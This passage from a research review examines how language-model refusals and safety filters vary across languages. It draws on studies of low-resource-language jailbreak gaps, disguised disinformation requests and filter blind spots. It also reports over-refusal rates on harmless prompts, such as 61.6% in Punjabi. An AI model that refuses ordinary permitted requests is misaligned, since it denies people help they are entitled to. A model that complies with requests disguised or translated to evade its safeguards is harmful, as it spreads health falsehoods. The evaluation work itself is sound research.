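Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided that problem in *Minionese* by training a separate classifier for each of 18 languages. They also paired every harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the classifiers easily detected harm from the models' internal states in languages such as Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, even where the models often answered harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers' performance fell towards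 chance in the later stages of processing.

The results support each account for different languages. The models seem to detect harm but not act on it in languages they handle moderately well, and to miss it in languages they handle very poorly.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, August 2026) found an action failure in Sarvam-30B, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model built for English and the major Indian languages. Midway through processing, the direction that marks a request as harmful was nearly the same in English as in five Indian languages (a similarity of 0.90, where 1 is identical), but the signal was stronger in English.

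The languages diverged near the end of the model, where it produces its answer. Sarvam-30B contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Kompella and Mahajan compared the ten experts most associated with harmful requests in each language. The overlap between English and the Indian languages was 0.43 in the middle of the model but only 0.03 at the end. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this drop may be why a refusal can fail in one language alone.

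A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar split between experts and answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages, compared with 7% in English. But models are likely to still recognize harmful requests in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Punjabi and Malayalam, particularly if they were built for those languages.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested languages with much less digital text. Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, harmful and harmless requests barely formed separate clusters, even though the harmless requests were unrelated to the harmful ones and so should have been easy to separate.

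The number of speakers doesn't explain this ranking. Tajik is closely related to Persian and has over 8 million native speakers, more than Belarusian. But it uses the Cyrillic alphabet, and developers have far less Tajik text and software to work with. Belarusian closely resembles Russian, which may help.

Action failure therefore looks like the better explanation for mid-sized languages, and recognition failure for the smallest ones and for requests that closely resemble harmless ones. A developer might correct an action failure with a few dozen examples, but a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Amharic probably needs more Amharic text and training.

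### Refusals in Somali

A low refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model is giving harmful answers. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. A Claude model sorted most of the replies into refusals, answers and unclear text, and Dahir, a native speaker, labelled the 34 that it declined to judge. Since there were 100 requests per language, the counts are also percentages:

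| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Answered in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

The gap in refusals between English and Somali is between 40 and 93 percentage points. But for three of the models, most Somali replies were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. The gap in harmful answers is much smaller. Llama went from 0 in English to 12 in Somali, Gemma went from 0 to 10, and Qwen stayed at 4. Aya gave fewer harmful answers in Somali (4) than in English (17).

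Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma gave helpful replies to 32% of them, and the other three models to 2% or fewer. Aya refused 34% of the requests. These models would be of little use to a Somali speaker, so much of the refusal gap reflects poor Somali rather than a specific weakness in refusing.

Gemma refused the most Somali requests, but it was also the only model whose harmful answers included coherent Somali passages (nine of its ten).

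The gap was smallest for misinformation, averaging 53 points across the four models. That category had only 15 requests and covered many kinds of false claims, so the result is weak evidence about health misinformation.

The benchmark has other weaknesses. One person translated the requests, checked the labels and graded the harmless replies. The English requests came from well-known public tests that may have been in the models' training data, while the Somali versions were new, which could have widened the gap. The models also received an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", which may have had more effect on English requests.

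### False refusals in Indian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each language. Of these, 45 concerned health misinformation and 125 were harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala.

The highest rate of false refusals was 61.6%, for Mistral-7B in Punjabi. Qwen1.5-7B refused 33.6% of the harmless prompts in Hindi, which has more digital text than most of the other languages. Meta's Llama 4, a larger model, still refused 23.2% in Telugu. With 125 prompts, the margin of error on that figure is about 7 points.

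These are among the worst results from 120 combinations of model and language. Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini had the lowest false refusal rates. Overall, the models refused roughly 4–9% of the harmless prompts.

The labels don't show why a model refused. It may have mistaken an ordinary Punjabi question for a harmful one, or declined because it couldn't handle Punjabi. Sometimes a model refuses harmful and harmless requests at similar rates. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones. In Swahili, it refused 22.9% of harmful requests and only 9.0% of harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have made its refusals look better in Yoruba than in Swahili.

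Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasise that only 12.8% of prompts received the same safety label in all 12 languages. This figure makes the labels look less consistent than they are, because a single different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If a model gave its usual label 85% of the time in each language, and the exceptions were independent, all 12 would match only 14% of the time (0.85¹²). The paper's separate consistency scores for individual models range from 58% to 85%, with Grok-3 the most consistent.

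### Training in twelve European languages

The comparisons so far can't show how much of a model's refusal behaviour came from English training, because developers rarely publish their full training data. For a more controlled experiment, Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal as the better answer and a harmful reply as the worse one. They started with versions of Llama that answered most harmful requests, so nearly all the refusals afterwards came from the new training.

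The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization to train an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model on different mixes of languages. They classed English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as lower-resource. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

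| Training data | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.2% | 68.7% | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| English only | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Six high-resource languages | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| All except English | 1.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.0% |

In the 70B model, English training alone removed 87% of the harmful answers in the lower-resource languages. Hiring more English-speaking moderators can't improve a platform's enforcement in other languages in this way.

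The remaining failures varied widely by language. After English-only training, the model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 2.1% in Polish. Training in all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian figure to 1.5% and the Slovak one to 0.7%.

That improvement may not come entirely from the extra languages. The English-only set had 2,889 pairs and the full set had 34,668, so the model also saw 12 times as many examples. A fairer comparison would have divided 2,889 pairs among the 12 languages.

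The researchers trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. Training on English gave the best results, perhaps because the model already knew it best. The model then gave harmful answers to an average of 2.5% of requests across all 12 languages, compared with 20.8% after training on Latvian, which gave the worst results. English would be a sensible choice for a developer who could train on only one language.

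The paper's figures for the 8B model show fewer harmful answers overall after English-only training than after balanced training (2.5% against 3.5%). This also contradicts the paper's summary, which says that balanced training produced the fewest harmful answers in both models.

But the English-only 8B model often replied in the wrong language. The share of replies in the language of the request fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal of a Slovak request counts as safe, but a user who can't read English won't learn why the claim was false. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language.

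Multilingual training had little effect on general knowledge. On a multiple-choice test in several languages, the 70B model scored 73.0% before the training and 72.7% after training in all 12 languages. Its writing changed more. Another model graded short everyday texts, such as polite requests. The 70B model's texts usually became more fluent but contained more language errors, especially in the lower-resource languages. The 8B model's texts became less fluent and less correct in those languages.

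Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure false refusals, which could be a more serious problem. The better answer in every training pair was a refusal, so the training data had no examples of harmless requests that the model should answer. The requests covered crimes, hate, self-harm and similar subjects, but had no separate category for false health claims.

### Larger models

Most of these results come from open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026. Refusals seem to carry over better in larger models. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested Meta's ordinary releases of Llama 3.1. The 8B version gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests in the high-resource languages and 18.5% in the lower-resource ones, a gap of about 16 points. For the 70B version, the figures were 1.6% and 4.4%, a gap of about 3 points.

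Training also matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is much smaller than the 70B Llama, gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests in each of the 12 languages. Its refusals were almost always the same English sentence.

These are all official languages of EU countries, and even Latvian has far more digital text than Bashkir, so the results don't show that a larger model would refuse reliably in the languages where small models do worst. The commercial models in IndicSafe were stronger than the small open-weight ones but behind the leading models of late 2026.

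Under the threshold account, suppose better training raises the mean score of harmful English requests from 3.0 to 5.0, and the other language still scores 1.8 lower, at 3.2. If the threshold stays at 1.5, the model would refuse 99.98% of harmful requests in English and 95.5% in the other language. The gap would shrink from 55 points to about 4, but a harmful request in the other language would be nearly 200 times as likely to succeed as one in English.

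## Filters around the model and their uneven coverage of languages

If a model's refusals are less reliable in some languages, a developer can add a filter to block what the model misses. But filters usually learn from labelled examples too, and if most of those are in English, the filter may be weak in the same languages as the model.

A filter scores each request or answer on how likely it is to break a rule. If the score is above a set level, the user gets an error or a standard message instead of an answer. Platforms' detection software works similarly, except that a filter usually can't pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

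A filter can protect everyone and still widen a language gap. Take the invented refusal rates used earlier, 95% in English and 90% in another language. Suppose the filter stops 80% of the harmful requests that get past the model in English, but only 30% in the other language:

- English: 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% get through
- Other language: 0.10 × 0.70 = 7% get through

Without the filter, a harmful request was twice as likely to succeed in the other language. With the filter, it's seven times as likely.

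### One threshold for every language

Raising a filter's threshold makes it miss harmful text more often but flag harmless text less often. If ordinary text scores higher in one language than in another, the same threshold will produce a different mix of mistakes in each.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that a classifier that scores text for toxicity performed differently in French and Portuguese. Harmless statements that resembled hate speech typically scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 42% of these statements in French and 58% in Portuguese. It missed 54% of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults) in French and 25% in Portuguese.

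A lack of training examples doesn't explain the difference between French and Portuguese. The classifier's documentation lists French among its training languages and leaves out Portuguese, Dutch and Polish, but the classifier flagged slightly fewer harmless statements in Dutch and Polish than in French.

A separate threshold for each language would even out the mix of mistakes, but it wouldn't make the scores better at separating hateful statements from harmless ones. A hateful statement scored higher than a harmless one only 53% of the time in French and 62% in Portuguese, compared with 50% for guessing.

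### Copilot's block on election questions

The closest documented parallel to the platforms' uneven enforcement concerns elections rather than health. In spring 2024, the research group AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur found that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot could produce propaganda for the European Parliament election in the Netherlands. Microsoft promised safeguards and in May added a block on election questions.

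*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit that followed. The researchers wrote 100 English prompts that a citizen might ask, half about the EU election and half about the US presidential election. They machine-translated the prompts into German, French, Italian, Polish, Spanish, Dutch, Romanian, Swedish and Greek, and native speakers checked the translations. Software then submitted each prompt to Copilot twice in each of the ten languages, for a total of 2,000 queries.

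Copilot blocked 93% of the EU election prompts in English but only 23% in Greek. For the US election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. The auditors used Dutch internet addresses wherever they could, which kept the country largely the same, so the differences are good evidence that blocking varied by language rather than jurisdiction.

The highest and lowest blocking rates among ten languages will always differ somewhat by chance. If Copilot had blocked half of the prompts in every language, and the second attempt at each prompt added no information, the expected difference would be about 22 percentage points. The actual differences were 70 and 76 points.

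The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern. German has more native speakers than any other EU language and a great deal of digital text, but Copilot blocked more prompts in Polish than in German. Stanusch and colleagues suggest the cause could be too little data, technical oversights, or decisions Microsoft did not explain.

A smaller test suggests that the words used to name an election affected whether Copilot blocked a prompt. The auditors took ten prompts in five languages and swapped those words. Copilot blocked 91% of the versions with US election terms but 72% of those with EU terms. In Dutch, the figures were 74% and 39%. Microsoft had introduced the block after an investigation of Dutch propaganda about the EU election, yet it still missed most of the Dutch prompts with EU terms.

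Many of the prompts were ordinary questions, so these block rates differ from refusal rates for harmful requests. Blocking also withheld correct information, although Copilot directed users to Bing's search results. Stanusch and colleagues favour blocking because chatbots make factual errors about elections. For example, ChatGPT, which blocked very little, wrongly said that no EU country has compulsory voting. In a smaller test, Google's Gemini blocked 98% of the prompts. Blocking this broadly would be harder to defend for health questions, since people often need an answer about their medicine.

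#### A block on top of the model

Stanusch and colleagues distinguish between "active" and "passive" moderation. Active moderation adds a layer on top of the model that blocks an answer and shows a standard message. Passive moderation changes the model through further training. Code in Copilot's web page suggested that its election block was a separate layer.

The distinction matters because a company can add, tighten or loosen a separate layer without retraining the model. It can therefore quickly fix a gap or remove the protection, and outsiders may not notice the removal.

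Three months after the first tests, the auditors entered 50 EU election prompts by hand in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. Blocking had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and it was also roughly 30% in Dutch and Romanian. The gap between English and Polish had narrowed, but most English prompts now got an answer.

Anyone tracking only the gap between languages would have recorded an improvement. Microsoft may have relaxed the block because the European election was over, but the auditors noticed the change by chance and found no clear public explanation.

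### Filters in ten African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements of filters. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with about 1,000 test requests in each.

The researchers had a language model write scenarios set in particular African countries, then two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Because the four requests share a scenario, it is harder for a filter to classify them correctly by recognising the subject alone. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected machine translations of them.

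The main measure is the weighted F1 score, which falls when a filter misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, random guessing would score about 50%, and a filter that flagged everything would score 33%. Nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Larger filters did not always do better; the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma outperformed the 27-billion-parameter version.

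Filters with similar scores could fail in opposite ways. WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard models tended to miss harmful requests, while the other filters more often flagged harmless ones. A Hausa speaker might therefore find one chatbot too permissive and another unhelpful, even if both used the same underlying model.

General-purpose models often did better than the specialised filters. Commercial models had much lower rates of both kinds of error, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. A 9-billion-parameter open-weight model adapted to African languages averaged 90.6%. A developer could use such models as filters, but running a large model on every request costs more than running a small one.

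More training examples also helped. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter filter on an expanded version of their data, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. It still did better in English. The same language model generated the training and test requests, so the filter may have learned that model's style and could do worse on requests from real users.

#### Counting refusals in these languages

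As in the Somali test described earlier, poor language skills can look like caution. Azime and colleagues found many replies that gave no help only because they were incoherent or incomplete, which they call "incidental non-assistance". A language model graded the replies on a scale of 0 to 100. In the African languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32 for safety but 8 for language quality, compared with 76 and 74 in English. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger commercial model, scored 97 for safety in the African languages and 99 in English.

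The software that counts refusals can be unreliable too. An existing refusal detector that didn't cover African languages had an F1 score below 70, while one trained on the AfriGuard data scored over 90. Researchers who rely on the older kind could mistake its errors for differences in how models behave.

### Harmful words and harmful conduct

A shortage of examples may not be the only problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* argues that filters both flag too much and miss too much because they react more to words and surface patterns than to what a message does. The paper tested five open systems on hate speech in 11 languages. The test also included harmless statements, some of which were replies that quoted hateful remarks to condemn them.

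The table shows three of the systems: a list of offensive words and two filters built on language models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless statements flagged and the second is the share of implicit hate missed.

| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Italian | 33% / 75% | 26% / 11% | 59% / 1% |
| German | 31% / 83% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
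| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The word list flagged no harmless Hindi statements because its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script, while the test statements were in Latin letters, which many people use to write Hindi online. Its treatment of Hindi would have looked perfect if only false refusals had been counted.

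The two newer filters perform similarly in English and Italian, the worst-served language in Avaaz's samples. The large gaps are in Arabic and romanised Hindi, although PolyGuard's training covered both languages. Arabic speakers judged the Arabic statements more reliably than the filters did, with individual annotators averaging 86% accuracy across the hateful and harmless cases.

Better filters had larger gaps between languages. In the nine other languages, the chance that a hateful statement scored above a harmless one averaged 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard and 81% for the larger one. In Arabic the figure rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 54%. Azime and colleagues likewise found that filters with stronger English results often had larger gaps. This is partly arithmetic, because a filter that barely beats guessing in English can't do much worse in Swahili.

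There is fairly strong evidence that these five filters rely on surface form. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, they were worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful statements from harmless ones. But the language-model filters were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, and each language had only about 20 sentence templates for implicit hate.

As a remedy, the paper proposes filters that recognise harmful conduct, such as asking a child to keep a secret. It predicts that these would work more evenly across languages because the same conduct occurs everywhere, even though the words differ. Nobody has tested this, since the necessary test sets don't exist. Its authors also have a commercial interest in the idea because they founded or advise a company that develops this kind of detection.

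A filter that reacts to wording could miss a calmly written health falsehood but block a correction that repeats it, much as the small version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the replies that condemned hate speech. Judging what a text does in a conversation would help less with health claims, because a real vaccine statistic and an invented one can both be used to inform or persuade. To tell them apart, a filter needs accurate medical knowledge as well as an understanding of the language.

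### Google's removal of two health answers

AI companies can also remove an answer after people have seen it. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, Google stopped showing them for two searches that asked which liver test results are normal, after The Guardian reported that the summaries were misleading. They gave many numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with liver disease might have wrongly thought their results were normal.

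Two days after The Guardian reported the removals, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced a summary. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that the information "was not inaccurate" in many instances.

Google removed the summaries for particular search phrases, not for the whole subject. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports the British Liver Trust's finding that a search for "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced the same kind of summary. Facebook had a similar problem when it labelled one version of a false post and missed reworded copies. Google may have covered more phrases since. In November, the British Liver Trust, now called Liver UK (2026), joined other health charities in asking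 the British government for safety standards for AI health information and monitoring of its effects on patients.

Neither news report covers the same questions in other languages. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found Google's summaries for 97.6% of 499 Chinese queries and 97.0% of 499 English ones. A Chinese version of the liver question would therefore probably have produced a summary, unless Google had removed that one as well.

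The translated summary might not contain the same error, because the language of a query affects which sources Google uses. For *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) ran 120 health queries in several countries. For searches in Japan, 17% of the cited sources were Japanese when the query was in English and 58% when it was in Japanese, so checking the English answer is a poor way to check the Japanese one.

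Google apparently also withheld AI summaries from an entire health topic, COVID-19. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, AI summaries appeared for 51% of health queries in the seven countries that had the feature, but for only 1% of COVID-19 queries. In 2025, they appeared for 66% of COVID-19 queries. Because the queries were the same, their wording can't explain the increase.

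Aral and colleagues link the change to President Trump's January 2025 order against government efforts to combat online misinformation. But the study has only two rounds of data, so it can't show when or why Google made the change. Google was also rapidly expanding the feature on other subjects.

Blocking a whole topic can catch rewordings that nobody has reported, and translations if the software recognises the topic in each language. But it also withholds accurate answers about that topic.

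## What tests of health requests show

Someone who believes that the measles vaccine causes infertility might ask a chatbot for three quite different things:

- **A false text**, such as a Facebook post warning parents that the vaccine causes infertility. The chatbot should refuse.
- **Advice that assumes the false belief**, such as whether a vaccinated daughter should freeze her eggs. The chatbot should correct the belief.
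- **Ordinary information**, such as the vaccine's common side effects. The chatbot should answer accurately.

A chatbot can treat languages evenly on one of these and unevenly on another. Researchers have tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, on several of them, and the gaps they found differ a great deal.

### Six chatbots in English

Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of the first kind of request in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. Between 27 and 30 November 2025, they gave six chatbots 90 requests for disinformation on six false health claims, including that vaccines cause autism, that sunscreen causes cancer and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Thirty of the requests were direct, and 60 had a disguised purpose.

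| Chatbot (model) | Wrote disinformation, direct requests | Wrote disinformation, indirect requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 46 of 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 52 of 60 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 35 of 60 |

With 30 direct requests, the 17-point difference between Grok and Copilot could easily be due to chance. The difference between those two and the three chatbots that wrote nothing false is much too large to be due to chance. But a chatbot that scored 0 out of 30 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

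The reviewers counted a text as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact with no correction or disclaimer, so these figures are not exactly refusal rates. A chatbot that wrote the whole article but added a clear warning that it was untrue would have passed, although a user could delete the warning in a few seconds.

Judged on direct requests alone, Gemini would have ranked level with ChatGPT and Claude. A translated test that used only direct requests could likewise miss a large gap between languages in how a chatbot handles indirect requests.

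#### Copilot's decline

An earlier round in 2023 used the same kind of direct request. Claude 2 refused every request. ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and a chatbot running Meta's Llama 2 refused only 7 of 150 requests (5%), according to The Star's *Generative AI assistants can be prompted to create mass health disinformation* (2024). The 2023 round covered two false claims and the 2025 round covered six, so the comparison is rough, but ChatGPT and Gemini clearly improved at refusing direct requests.

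Modi and colleagues write that Copilot refused every direct request for disinformation in 2023 and complied with almost half of them in 2025. But The Star reports that Copilot had already stopped refusing when the researchers returned 12 weeks after their first tests in 2023. Copilot's block on election questions also weakened within months.

In 2023 Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on GPT-4, yet Copilot refused the health requests and ChatGPT complied. By late 2025 Copilot complied and ChatGPT refused, although they ran on closely related models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The underlying model therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether a chatbot refuses. Filters and hidden instructions also vary between products.

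All 90 requests were in English, so the study measures gaps between products but not between languages. A study of Facebook that collected only English posts would likewise have missed the problem in Italian. The results are also a year old, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since.

Researchers could translate the 90 requests next, but that would test only falsehoods that are well known in English. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, warns against relying solely on translated English tests and recommends studying language together with local health beliefs, trust in doctors and the use of messaging apps.

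### False articles in eight languages

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, came closer to testing the language gap. They collected false claims that had circulated in 2025 in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and Arab countries, using local fact-checkers as sources. They turned the claims into 440 requests for articles and translated each into English, Arabic, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu. Native speakers then judged whether the models had written the article or refused.

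Some of the claims are about health, such as one that an HPV vaccine causes infertility, but many are about politicians, religion or the economy. The published results combine the health claims with the rest, so they are only indirect evidence about health disinformation.

Llama 3.3 70B refused 31% of the requests about Nigeria in English, 12% in Urdu and none in Nepali. GPT-4o refused 23% of the requests about Cameroon in English, 7% in French and none in Urdu. These are some of the larger differences, and each percentage is based on only 50 to 60 requests. But the requests were translations of one another, so the differences between languages can't be due to subject, as they might be in Avaaz's samples of Facebook posts.

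The amount of digital text in a language doesn't fully explain how models respond to requests in it. French has plenty of text, yet there is still a gap between English and French. Igbo has little, yet GPT-4o wrote fewer false articles in Igbo than in the other languages, perhaps because it tends to decline when it understands a request poorly. Khan and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's compliance in each language and that language's share of a large collection of web text, although with eight languages the test could have detected only a strong one.

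Refusals were rare even in English, probably in part because of the requests themselves. Most asked for an article without hinting that the claim was false. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both came out in 2024 and may have had no basis for recognising a 2025 rumour as false. The old myths in the Modi test are much easier to recognise, so the two sets of refusal rates aren't comparable.

#### Named people and countries

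The researchers then ran a much larger test on Llama 3.3 alone. They replaced the country or person in each claim with one from each of 195 countries, which produced about 670,000 articles and refusals across the eight languages. Llama itself sorted the replies. The table gives its refusal rates for two types of claim.

| False claim about | English | French | Farsi | Igbo | Urdu | Arabic | Nepali | Turkish |
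|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public figure | 59% | 63% | 42% | 38% | 32% | 31% | 24% | 17% |
| A country | 23% | 30% | 38% | 24% | 26% | 20% | 19% | 10% |

For claims about public figures, the model was far more careful in English and French than in the other languages. Most of that advantage disappeared for claims about countries, where the model refused more often in Farsi and Urdu than in English. The HPV vaccine request is a claim about a country because it names the one that developed the vaccine. A model's good record in English on false quotations from politicians may therefore be a poor predictor of how it handles false claims about vaccines.

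The ranking of languages is somewhat uncertain. Native speakers had found that Llama wrote more than 97% of the requested articles in Nepali, but the figure was closer to 80% in the larger test. Either the substituted names made the model refuse more often, or it misclassified some of its own Nepali articles as refusals. Its classifications matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time overall, and less often in Igbo.

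Compliance also varied with the country in the claim. In English, Llama wrote 66% of the false articles about the United States and 82% of those about Yemen. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with lower scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation was modest (−0.35), so the index accounts for about an eighth of the variation between countries.

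The researchers changed the country the article was about, not the user's country, so none of this is a jurisdiction gap. A person in Yemen and a person in Ohio who sent the same request would presumably have been treated the same. But false articles about Yemen are most likely to harm people in Yemen, whatever language they read them in.

A filter would not have closed these gaps. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 43% of the requests in English, 50% in Urdu and only 9% in Igbo. It did much better than earlier versions, mainly because Meta had added a category for defamation. That category covers harm to people's reputations, so it is unlikely to catch an invented claim about a vaccine.

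#### Evidence of smaller gaps

Not every study finds a language gap. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with requests for disinformation at similar, high rates in English, Spanish and Hindi. Public health was the most common topic among the requests the models refused. They suggest that there may have been too few safeguards for a difference between languages to appear.

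The public health result is encouraging for English, Spanish and Hindi. But developers gave COVID-19 an unusual amount of attention, and models may be less careful about a local herbal cure.

Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested requests confined to medicine. Their benchmark covers 15 languages, which they divide into three groups by the amount of digital text available. One part asks for unsafe or misleading medical advice in a disguised form. The refusal rates for three of the 13 models were:

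| Model | High-resource (8 languages) | Mid-resource (3) | Low-resource (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 53% | 59% |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 45% | 47% | 70% |

The two commercial models did worst in the middle group of languages (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali). The table averages English with Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and four other languages, so the gap between English and any one language could be larger than it shows.

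Qwen 2 1.5B is a very small model, and it seems unlikely that it is really more careful in Hausa or Somali than in English. The judge, a GPT-4o model, had only two labels, one for safe replies and refusals and one for unsafe content, so it could easily have labeled an incoherent Somali reply as safe. The same problem made small models look cautious in Dahir's Somali test.

### Correcting false beliefs about cancer

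A patient might ask which treatment to choose "since surgery spreads cancer," taking that false claim for granted. To answer safely, the chatbot has to notice the assumption and contradict it.

Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Safer in Translation?*, tested this in Hindi, Marathi, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. They took 500 questions with false assumptions from an English benchmark called Cancer-Myth, and a native speaker translated them into each language. GPT-4o graded every answer:

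- **1** if it identified the false assumption and dealt with it,
- **0** if it showed some awareness but didn't fully deal with it,
- **−1** if it missed the assumption.

The study reports a correction rate, which is the share of answers that scored 1, and a correction score, which is the average grade multiplied by 100. Subtracting the score from the rate gives the share of answers that missed the assumption completely. In Tamil, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correction rate of 10.0% and a score of −69.2, so it completely missed the assumption in 79.2% of its answers.

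| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo: corrected / missed | GPT-4 Turbo: corrected / missed | GPT-4o: corrected / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 48% / 17% | 75% / 6% | 85% / 2% |
| Marathi | 22% / 62% | 73% / 17% | 78% / 9% |
| Malayalam | 15% / 75% | 56% / 21% | 86% / 2% |
| Telugu | 14% / 68% | 51% / 21% | 82% / 3% |
| Tamil | 10% / 79% | 46% / 26% | 85% / 4% |

The oldest model, from 2023, corrected nearly five times as many false assumptions in Hindi as in Tamil. GPT-4o corrected cancer myths fairly evenly across these five languages, with a gap of under 8 points between the best and worst. However, its refusals to write false articles varied widely between languages in the study by Khan and colleagues.

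GPT-4o graded its own answers, which may have raised its scores. The grader's instructions were in English for every language, and the researchers checked only a sample of its judgements by hand. These problems could affect some languages more than others. But the differences for GPT-3.5 Turbo are so large that grading errors probably don't explain all of them.

The study's title raises the possibility that models are safer in translation, but its English figures are not strong support for this. GPT-4o corrected only 6% of the assumptions in English, compared with 78–86% in the Indian languages. The English figures come from the original benchmark's published results, on a slightly larger set of 585 questions, and the researchers warn that they are not directly comparable. The original questions were also designed to mislead models in English, and a question that depends on subtle wording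 may stop being misleading once translated.

Ghosh and colleagues tried to measure the same ability in 15 languages by having users state a mistaken medical belief. They scored each reply by how similar its wording was to a correct answer, minus how similar it was to an answer that agreed with the user. A positive score means the reply was closer to the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.060 in high-resource languages and 0.039 in low-resource ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.041 in both.

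Such small numbers are hard to interpret because a measure of similarity may barely distinguish a correction from an endorsement. For example, "the vaccine causes infertility" and "the vaccine does not cause infertility" have nearly the same wording. The grades in the Indian study are easier to interpret, despite their flaws.

### Answering accurately

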